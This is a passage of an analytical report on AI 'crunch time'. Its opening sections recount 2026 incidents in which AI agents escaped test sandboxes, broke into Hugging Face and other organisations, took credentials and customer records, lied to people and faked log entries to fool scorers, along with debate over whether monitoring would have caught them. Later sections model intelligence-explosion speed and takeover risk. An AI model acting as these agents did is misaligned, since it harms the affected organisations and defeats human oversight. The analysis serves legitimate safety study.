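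The next case came from outside the big AI companies. In late October, WorkOS, which makes software for developers, noticed unusual activity in an internal sales tool and found that somebody had taken customer records in bulk. A security researcher then came forward and said an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox during tests and taken them, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026).

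| Case | First known action | Worst known harm | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 12 May (message board); 10 July (stolen credentials) | Access to dozens of servers and some private data | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI's alarm on 19 July |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | April | Credentials and access to real company data | Anthropic, 23–24 July |
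| AISI's live-internet runs | 25 July | Attempted attacks; no real-world harm found | AISI, 28 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | Not given | Access to non-public files; no sign of patient records | Public by September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Contact with an outside chatbot | OpenAI; public by 25 September |
| WorkOS | 25 October | Loss of customer records | WorkOS, 30 October |

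Slow disclosure is common. Manifold Security, an AI security company, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclosure. That is a poor measure of how long discovery takes, since a company may know for weeks before it tells anyone. It also leaves out undiscovered cases.

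### The case for leaving the judgement alone

On the milder reading, the judgement stands because the harm was small, the motives were narrow and people caught the agents. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own cases. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had some reason to believe everything they met was part of the exercise. The Hugging Face agents had less excuse, but Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write that company's technical account, also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

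The test conditions probably made the models behave worse. OpenAI afterwards found that the rate at which a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic thought the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. This is good evidence about the public versions, but not much evidence about models that companies test or use internally with fewer protections.

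The milder reading doesn't easily explain some of the behaviour. METR found agents volunteering for experiments that were likely to make them fail in order to help the others, which an agent that only wanted to pass its own test wouldn't do. The AISI agent lied to real people, and in some runs agents went beyond their remit even though they had the instructions they needed to finish the exercise properly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also described new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed in a model staff were using internally, so the trouble wasn't confined to hacking exercises.

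Saying that people caught the agents also gives them too much credit. Anthropic looked for break-ins only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found some from as far back as April. The two affected organisations that it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

### The case against relying on monitoring

The scale of the break-ins and the delay in detecting them support a darker reading. Hundreds of agents knowingly worked together far beyond their authority, and they had finished breaking into Hugging Face before OpenAI's alarm went off. Anyone who argues that monitoring would stop a misaligned model has to explain how this got past OpenAI.

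On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a letter accusing the company's agents of a wider campaign to evade safeguards than OpenAI had disclosed. The office also raised reports that the company had restricted independent auditing, and that GPT-6 Astra was harder to audit and more prone to deception. The wiki sites bear out the accusation of a wider campaign, but the letter isn't proof of the reports about auditing and deception.

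The biggest problem for the darker reading is that OpenAI's monitors weren't running during these tests, though the company had been using them to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the claim probably overstates how well its July monitors would have done. Still, the episode is better evidence of where companies had put their monitors than of how well the monitors work.

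The agents also did little to hide from people. At least 20% of those METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to fake some entries, all in small experiments. Whenever they gave a reason, they said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. They seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which a human investigator would read first. But people rely on the same records, so an agent that wanted to deceive a person could fake them in the same way.

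The darker reading is right about monitoring as companies practised it in the first half of 2026. It gives much less reason to think that catastrophe was close, because these agents were chasing a test score and writing their plans in readable text. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in August seems about the right size. Mother Jones traced the alarm among AI safety researchers that autumn mainly to METR's November measurement of how fast AI development was moving at Anthropic.

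### What would settle the dispute

The judgement would be much weaker if agents hid from people rather than from a scorer, and kept their access after their task was over. It would be weaker still if they did so with monitoring switched on and the monitors reported nothing. Either case would undercut both the claim that the models have no lasting aims and the claim that somebody would notice.

The milder reading would gain the most support if monitors repeatedly caught attempts early, by models at least as capable as those of July. The September escape is the closest case so far. OpenAI had by then announced that it would monitor the reasoning of its strongest models in all training and tests where they could use tools. An agent still got out, which is a bad sign for containment, but OpenAI stopped the run and made the escape public within five days, which is more encouraging about detection.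 One case is weak evidence, though, and a hidden operation that succeeded wouldn't produce an incident report. A long period without reported incidents would therefore be weaker evidence than a series of failed attempts.

A fuller inquiry into the July attack could also help. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's fixes deal with the cause. METR and OpenAI left these questions out of the August investigation. OpenAI's own review partly answers them. It found that agents increasingly communicated without authorisation and probed off-limits systems during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training had rewarded the probing. If training explains the agents' behaviour in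 July, companies that keep training in the same way should expect to see it again in more capable models.

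## Why would danger peak around human-level research ability?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get a good test score, and Hugging Face could still cut them off. People who expect crunch time think AI systems will become much harder to stop over a short period that begins when they match human AI researchers. Their reasoning has five steps, although many versions omit the last.

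1. AI research is among the first kinds of skilled work that AI automates.
2. Once AI does AI research, its other abilities improve much faster too.
3. Safety research speeds up less, and so do institutions such as governments.
4. AI systems become able to seize control before anyone can verify their aims.
5. After that the danger falls, because people or their AI systems have learned how to make very capable AI safe.

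Without the claim that danger eventually falls, the argument describes only rising danger, not a peak. That claim also has the least evidence, since it concerns conditions nobody has observed.

### Why AI research would come early

In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released in summer 2026, Greenblatt made a detailed case that AI research would be automated early. AI companies are trying especially hard to automate their own field, and the field suits the way they train models. A company can set a model a huge number of small exercises, such as training a tiny model on eight chips, and reward whatever works. A researcher trying to halve a model's training time can see when she is halfway there, whereas mathematicians often can't tell how close an unfinished proof is to working. Improvements also tend to add up rather than interfere with one another. Finding mistakes makes a good exercise too,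 because the company can plant a subtle bug in training code and check whether the model spots it.

Some of the work is harder to practise because a company gets only a few tries at its largest experiments. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are most likely to struggle with the judgement calls on those. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, also doubted that a company could easily train a model to come up with a new way of thinking about a problem. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallower field than mathematics and depends more on good intuition about experiments. He said models could already match mediocre researchers, which isn't much help because companies want good ones.

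### Would every other ability follow?

The weakest step in the argument for a rapid climb in capabilities is the one from AI research to everything else. Greenblatt's median guess was that full automation would produce four or five years of AI progress in a single year. Five years is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a different route to rapid change, in which AI adds a vast amount of labour to research of every kind. This could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stopped growing and AI never set off a feedback loop in its own software.

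Patel doubted that an AI superb at checkable work would also be good at running a chip factory or getting a bill through Congress. A company can't turn those jobs into self-contained exercises, so a model building its own successor would struggle to tell whether the successor had become good at them. Greenblatt answered that models have improved a lot even at work that is hard to check, and that companies could train them in the general skill of learning on the job. He said that in an hour, a current model can understand unfamiliar code about as well as a person could in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

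The link would be even weaker in the unlucky case that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, where the first AI systems to automate AI research are poor even at safety research. They might only be able to help the next model learn from fewer examples. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that such a system doesn't sound very threatening, since it couldn't invent weapons or take over anything.

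Cotra compared the narrow system to AlphaFold, a program that is very good at predicting how proteins fold but has no broad awareness of the world. She worried that such a system, searching almost blindly through ways of building AI, might hit on one that became generally capable very quickly. For six months or a year before that happened, people could know that crunch time had begun and still have no AI that could help them.

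Greenblatt doesn't expect such lopsided systems, because the models he uses are fairly good at most parts of research and extremely good at some. He also thinks AI wouldn't need political skill to be dangerous if it were good enough at designing chips, factories and robots. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how to talk to Parliament.

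So if systems were narrow, the danger would remain but be less closely tied to research ability. If skill spread slowly from AI research to other work, the dangerous moment would come whenever the broader abilities did, perhaps years later. If a narrow system found a general design, the danger would come at about the expected time, with no useful period before it. Harmful skills could also come first. Wiblin's example was a model trained specially to design viruses, arriving before any model that understood medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures.

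### Why safety would fall behind

How far safety work would lag depends on the kind of work. Cotra expects AI to be worse at a job the less the job resembles machine-learning research or software engineering, which would make it weaker at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. But much safety research does resemble those fields, and her friends who were getting large speed-ups from AI in 2025 were safety researchers. The lag may therefore be smaller inside AI companies than outside them. Faster research won't cut the time a parliament takes to pass a law from two years to two months. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that a burst of capability gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

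Meanwhile, developers would also have to work out the aims of each new system. In a 2025 post on its alignment blog, Anthropic called this one of the most important research problems in the world. It thought the field was unlikely to solve the problem well enough in time, and even less likely to know that it had. If the AI systems helping with the work were misaligned, developers would at best be unable to trust their most capable tools, and at worst would trust them and miss the sabotage.

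A misaligned system could have a reason to take control even if its aims had nothing to do with power. *The Problem* (August 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish needs no feelings about its opponent to plan around every obstacle to a win. An AI with a long and difficult project in the real world would need the same persistence, and anybody who might switch it off or change its goal would be an obstacle. That persistence might be only a nuisance while the AI is weaker than people, but it becomes an enormous problem once the AI is smarter than them.

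### The safety tax

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in late 2024 that the danger probably peaks a little above human level, in an era of mild to moderate superintelligence. He based this on how the safety tax, the amount of safety work needed alongside capability work, would change as AI became more powerful. People can meet this requirement if they are able to do enough safety work and competitors can agree not to skimp on it.

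Most technologies do little to help people make them safe. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or agree on a treaty. AI might help with both, so each generation of AI could change how hard it is to make the next one safe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs one unit of safety work for every ten units of capability work, which takes about 9% of its research budget. If AI then makes capability research 20 times as productive but safety research only four times as productive, the same budget split produces 50 units of capability work for each unit of safety work. The company would have to raise the safety share to a third to restore the ten-to-one ratio. If the multipliers were swapped, it would need to spend only about 2% on safety.

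Cotton-Barratt thought the tax would be low for the first AI systems about as smart as people, because they would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. An escaped system would struggle to build its own power base. It would also struggle to become a leading AI developer, which takes enormous computing power and would be hard to do in secret. It could hide inside an AI company and quietly steer its research, but the company would have all the physical power and would be watching for this.

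The 2026 break-ins weakened the argument about parasites, because OpenAI wasn't looking as carefully as Cotton-Barratt assumed a company would. However, the agents that got into OpenAI's own research computers weren't trying to steer the company.

Cotton-Barratt expected the tax to be highest in the middle because AI's skills would be most uneven then. Before AI is superhuman at much, people set the pace in every field, so no field can get far ahead of the others. A very strong superintelligence could probably automate any kind of research, so the balance would depend on how much computing power people gave to each. In between, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and of little use for others. Cotton-Barratt accepted that AI could turn out to be better at safety research, but he expected capability research to have the advantage because it is easier to score and because recognising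 a safer direction may take a kind of philosophical judgement.

Cotton-Barratt thought that by the time strong superintelligence arrived, moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the theory of aligning smarter ones, and developers would have had plenty of practice. In his view, it should be possible in principle to build a mind that does the safe kind of thinking and needs little checking. People would also understand the dangers better, so it should be easier for them to agree to accept whatever burden safety still imposed. He wasn't very confident in this picture, and he admitted that a new kind of AI could make much of the practice obsolete.

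One reader put the chance that superintelligence would have good enough philosophical judgement by default at only 30–40%, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that he only needed AI systems to be good at questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test, and he thinks alignment is one of those questions. If developers had kept AI aligned up to that point, the risk of a later failure would be a small fraction of the total. This is plausible, but the alignment tax falls only if people have already got through the most dangerous period.

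### Where exactly is the peak?

Cotra and Bowman both plan around AI near human level, but neither thinks the first such systems are the most dangerous. Bowman could accept a little misalignment in them. In *The Checklist* (2024), he expected that a company would already have made most of its important decisions by the time AI was broadly superhuman. On this view, people's choices matter most around human level, though a catastrophe could come somewhat later.

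Greenblatt puts more of the risk after AI passes human level. In a 2024 reply to Bowman, he wrote that a high fraction of the risk seemed to come from building wildly superhuman AI, and that earlier risks were much easier to reduce. He wanted developers to stop at systems that roughly match the best human experts, and governments to hold everyone there for perhaps five years or more. He still put the risk from AI around human level at about 25% with only token effort on safety.

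On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he expected that AI would probably beat people at every job within a year of fully automating AI research. Unless somebody enforced a delay, the peak in risk he describes and the one Cotra describes might therefore fall within a year or two of each other. They disagree more about how to handle that period, since Cotra would rather advance slowly than stop for years and then jump.

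MIRI doubts that AI will stay near human level long enough to matter. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't show up in weaker, safer systems, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try".

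Go may be an unusual case. Critics from Redwood Research listed chess, essay writing and coding among the skills where AI did not quickly surpass people once it could do the work at all. A defender of MIRI's essay agreed that some of the essay's wording exaggerated the speed, and added that chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to far surpass them. One of the critics thought three years with human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, because people could study those systems and use them to work on the problem.

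Another defender said that a gradual approach would still involve a first critical try. Someone could raise a dragon in a city for years, but that experience wouldn't be much use once the dragon could burn the city down. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that success with weak systems proves a method will work on strong ones, but it is less convincing as a reply to Cotra or Greenblatt, because the analogy leaves out the possibility that weaker AI systems could help with research on stronger ones.

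### The years afterwards

People who agree on where the peak is could still disagree about how much of the total risk falls there. This example uses invented figures to compare two cases that differ only in how dangerous the world is after crunch time. The yearly hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year.

| Period | Length | Yearly hazard if later years are fairly safe | Sum | Yearly hazard if they are not | Sum |
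|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before crunch time | 5 years | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Crunch time | 1 year | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Afterwards | 10 years | 0.5% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Total | 16 years | | 16% | | 31% |
| Share that falls in the crunch year | | | 62.5% | | about 32% |

Adding up yearly hazards is slightly wrong, because a catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once. The proper calculation gives the crunch year about 65% of the risk in the safer case and 36% in the more dangerous one, so the conclusion is the same. By simple addition, the crunch year holds exactly half the risk if the later hazard is 0.9% a year. Counting 20 later years at 0.5%, instead of ten, cuts its share to about 48%.

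Cotton-Barratt's reasoning supports a low estimate of risk in the later years. Greenblatt's preferred delay might raise that estimate for a while, because in a world that had stopped at human level, somebody could build more capable systems in any given year. Harms that build up slowly would also raise it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response, so on their view humanity probably wouldn't survive to the later years without one.

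In the more dangerous case, the crunch year is still five times as dangerous as any other year. Someone who could make only one year safer should choose that one, but about two-thirds of the total risk would fall in the other years.

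## How long would crunch time last?

Estimates of how long crunch time would last range from about a week to several years, mainly because nobody knows whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI did the research itself. If it kept accelerating, crunch time could be over within months. If it sped up for a while and then slowed down, crunch time might have no clear end.

### The software feedback loop

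In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a simple case in which AI does all of the research and the company gets no new chips. Only software can improve, meaning everything other than the chips, such as training methods, data and the tools a model can use. They say software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers have improved by an equivalent amount.

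They start with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. But discoveries get harder to find, so the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

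If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes one and a half times as many as the one before, then the doublings speed up. The second arrives after another month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last. In theory, an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months. Doublings would come at a steady pace if the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, because the number of researchers doubles too.

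Eth and Davidson express this balance as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever put into the field. One software doubling takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so it multiplies the total by 2^(1/r). Each software doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last one. Twice as many researchers are doing that work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last one.

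The formula matches the cases that Eth and Davidson work out, in which each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 63% as long as the last if r is 3. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months. When r is above 1, the total time for all the doublings is the length of the first divided by one minus the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for the whole series |
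|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 13 years | Never ends |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | Never ends |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months | 27.5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 9.9 months | 10.2 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 8.0 months | 8.1 months |

The starting pace matters as much as r does. If the first doubling took one month, the total would be 3.4 months at r = 2 and about nine months at r = 1.2. Eth and Davidson guess that AI software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months when they wrote, might double every month or two once AI took over the research. In 2025, the chips that trained a leading model could then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

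A fizzle could also be fast. With a first doubling of one month and r = 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in 2025 from software and chips together, but the systems in this scenario could already do all of AI research.

Even in the explosive case, the early doublings take up most of the time. With r = 2, the first two doublings, which make software four times as good, take half of the ten months, and all later doublings happen in the other half. Anyone who plans to use the period should therefore count on the early months, when AI is least able to help but people have the best chance of checking its work.

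### Why the doublings would stop

Nobody expects the doublings to continue forever. With r = 2 and a first doubling of three months, the tenth would take four days and the twentieth about three hours. But a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to travel through the chips. As software approached these limits, r would fall towards zero.

The limits might be a long way off. Eth and Davidson point out that humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough for science. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations while growing up, while developers trained the biggest models of early 2025 with nearly a hundred times as many. If AI could learn as efficiently as a child, it could improve a lot before anybody needed more chips.

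Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tried to estimate how much room there is for efficiency to improve, mostly by asking various people how it could improve beyond the level of the brain, and by how much, and then having others review the answers. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one of the two called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a reader could reasonably use a much wider range and put more probability on a dramatic explosion.

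Growth is also limited by the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord focuses on this limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). With a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than exponential, but however large each improvement is, growth can't become infinite by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also uses the letter r, but in his version the speed of progress is proportional to current capability raised to the power r. Forethought's r = 2 corresponds to 1.5 on his scale, although both scales put the break-even point at 1.

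Companies currently spend months training each generation of their strongest models. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of building a bigger model. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Davidson separately estimates that the need to retrain would make the path from automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

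This makes the shortest estimates hard to believe unless AI can improve without lengthy training. Eth and Davidson think it could, through better tools or edits to existing models, but a crunch time of a few days would need nearly all the progress to come that way.

### What is r?

Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the work. Eth and Davidson rely most on an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which covers image recognition from 2012 to 2022. Epoch found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. It measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

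Epoch's central estimates of r for fields less like modern AI were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.6 for how much data a game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson also made a very crude estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this estimate with special caution.

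Eth and Davidson then adjust for two kinds of gains that the studies miss. Better tools and fine-tuning improve AI systems beyond what better training does, and AI systems learn to do new things as well as doing old things with less computing power. Each might double r, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips grew throughout the historical record but doesn't grow in their scenario.

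That cut is a judgement, and the length of crunch time depends heavily on it. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while at r = 2 the whole series of doublings ends within a year. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an accelerating software explosion at 30–60% if the supply of chips stopped growing and people didn't intervene. We can't tell from the historical evidence whether doublings would speed up or slow down.

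### Would research run out of computing power?

Researchers use chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. If a million AI researchers had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, most of them would add little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch's Josh You that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

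Heavy spending on experiments shows that they are useful, but not whether more thinking could replace them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had tried to measure this in 2025 using changes in the price of research staff relative to the price of computing power. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift sharply towards whichever gets cheaper, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. Their results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow as the finished models grow.

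Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for a bottleneck. They found that algorithms for pretraining improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale but 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models. Some improvements in algorithms may therefore help only when more computing power is available. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. With computing power fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 would double capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further would have no effect.

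Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. These are good reasons to doubt that research would stop, but weaker reasons to think it would keep accelerating, since Eth and Davidson accept that a company might have to run ever larger experiments to learn anything useful about its best models.

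Real companies will probably keep buying chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth would relieve much of the shortage over a crunch time of several years, but little of it over a few months.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Under full automation, doubling the software also doubles the research effort. Before that point, people still do part of the work, so only some of each improvement feeds back into research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

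They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows, the same as Forethought's r. They put it at 1 because both were growing about threefold a year. The second is how much capability rises with better algorithms, which is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmark results. The third is how much research effort rises with capability, and there is almost no direct evidence for it.

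They therefore calculated how much each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity, and found it was at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when measurements did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than two-thirds of what the loop needs. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the true figure is rising.

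The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical and has argued that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger. The 9% estimate implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which give 2–4% a point in the same calculation. The feedback would then have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

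Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The claim that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the figures are uncertain and it could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction. In a METR (2026) note, two of the authors called the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and said that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

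The speed-ups that companies measured later in 2026 aren't enough to settle this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the point at which improvements start to build on one another from one generation of AI to the next. In that model, progress can be fast without reaching this point, for example because the researchers are more productive to begin with, and it can also pass the point before anyone sees an acceleration.

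Passing it wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's computing use to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. I think early automation would quite likely look like this, with big gains on work that a computer can score and much smaller ones elsewhere.

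### Chips and robots

If software progress slowed down, other feedback loops might take over. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes one loop that runs through better chip designs and another that runs through the production of more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives rough prices for the production loop. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run can do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would then invest trillions of dollars in making more chips, and the income from those chips would pay for still more.

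The returns to chip research have been high. Eth and Davidson report that each doubling of cumulative research spending historically halved the price of computing power about seven times, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. They accept that these figures may be too high, because factories also improved through practice and scale. Even with high returns, this loop would start more slowly than the software loop because factories take time to build.

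Robots could eventually automate the physical work that AI progress depends on. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI systems could probably use human labour to build them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. The model is simple, but its result suggests that if software progress fizzles out, the dangerous period might only be postponed.

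### Days, months or years

The stated lengths are hard to compare because they start and stop at different points. Cotra's twelve months runs from automated AI research to superintelligence. An earlier estimate by Davidson, as reported in *The AI explosion might never happen*, had a median of 2.9 years and an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. That period starts much earlier, when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends when it can do all of them, so the two figures can both be right.

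| Length | Who or what gives it | What people could do with the time |
|---|---|---|
| About a week | The fastest case Cotra mentions among people worried about AI | Use only the safeguards and agreements already in place |
| 8–12 months | Cotra's default; r = 2 or 3 with a first doubling of three months | Put AI to work on safety research, but rely mostly on existing laws |
| 2–3 years | Davidson's earlier median; r = 1.2 | Test several generations of AI and pass some emergency laws |
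| 5 years or more | The slowest case Cotra mentions; r below 1 | Build factories, negotiate treaties and correct some early mistakes |

Cotra's plan needs a crunch time of six months or a year. If crunch time lasted only a week, the outcome would depend on the work done beforehand.

Twelve months is enough for the plan to work, but only if companies move quickly. If they took three months to recognise what was happening, they would lose the quarter of the period in which AI was easiest to check. A deliberate slowdown would help most in this scenario, because a few extra months would be a large fraction of the total.

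A crunch time of several years would make the plan much easier to carry out. Governments could respond, and developers could learn from the failures of one generation of models before building the next. But a slow crunch time would also be harder to tell apart from ordinary progress, so companies might spend the extra time making their models more capable.

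## What signs would show that crunch time had begun?

The clearest sign that crunch time had begun would be AI companies finding better ways to build AI at a much faster rate than before. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this would be "a very late but also very clear signal", and that a company that saw it should definitely sound the alarm. People can explain away each of the earlier signs. She said it was hard to find an indicator that gives enough warning to act on and that sceptics would accept as realistic.

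The table lists the main signs from earliest to latest. The order is a rough judgement, since a company could, for example, let AI review its code long before the AI was any good at it.

| Sign | When it would change | How far to trust it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | First | Not far | Models reach the top score, and tests leave out messy work |
| Length of task completed | Early | Fairly far, until the test runs out of long tasks | Few tasks are long enough for the best models |
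| Share of code written by AI | Early | Not far | More code can mean longer or less useful code |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | Early | Not far | People overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Controlled trials of uplift | In the middle | Far, if people will take part | Keen users refuse to work without AI |
| Share of changes both written and reviewed by AI | Middle to late | Fairly far | A careless company looks the same as an advanced one |
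| Rate of new research insights | Last | Furthest | Extra computing power looks like better research |

### Benchmarks and task length

Benchmarks are little use once models approach the top score, and high scores exaggerate what a model can do at work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real software problems. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed its tests.

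A sudden acceleration in scores isn't proof that AI is doing the research, because one good idea from human researchers could have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

METR's time horizon is more concrete. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model that manages only one-hour tasks is unlikely to run a research project. But METR needs tasks long enough that the best models fail them, and it has been running out. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used another index to estimate that Claude Mythos would have a time horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in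 the test was 30 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

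Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much research the extra code might represent, though this was his own view and some of his colleagues disagreed. If a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and AI helps only by increasing her code output eightfold, a standard economic model predicts that her research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI coding tools don't supply, so Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. The formula implies that research becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

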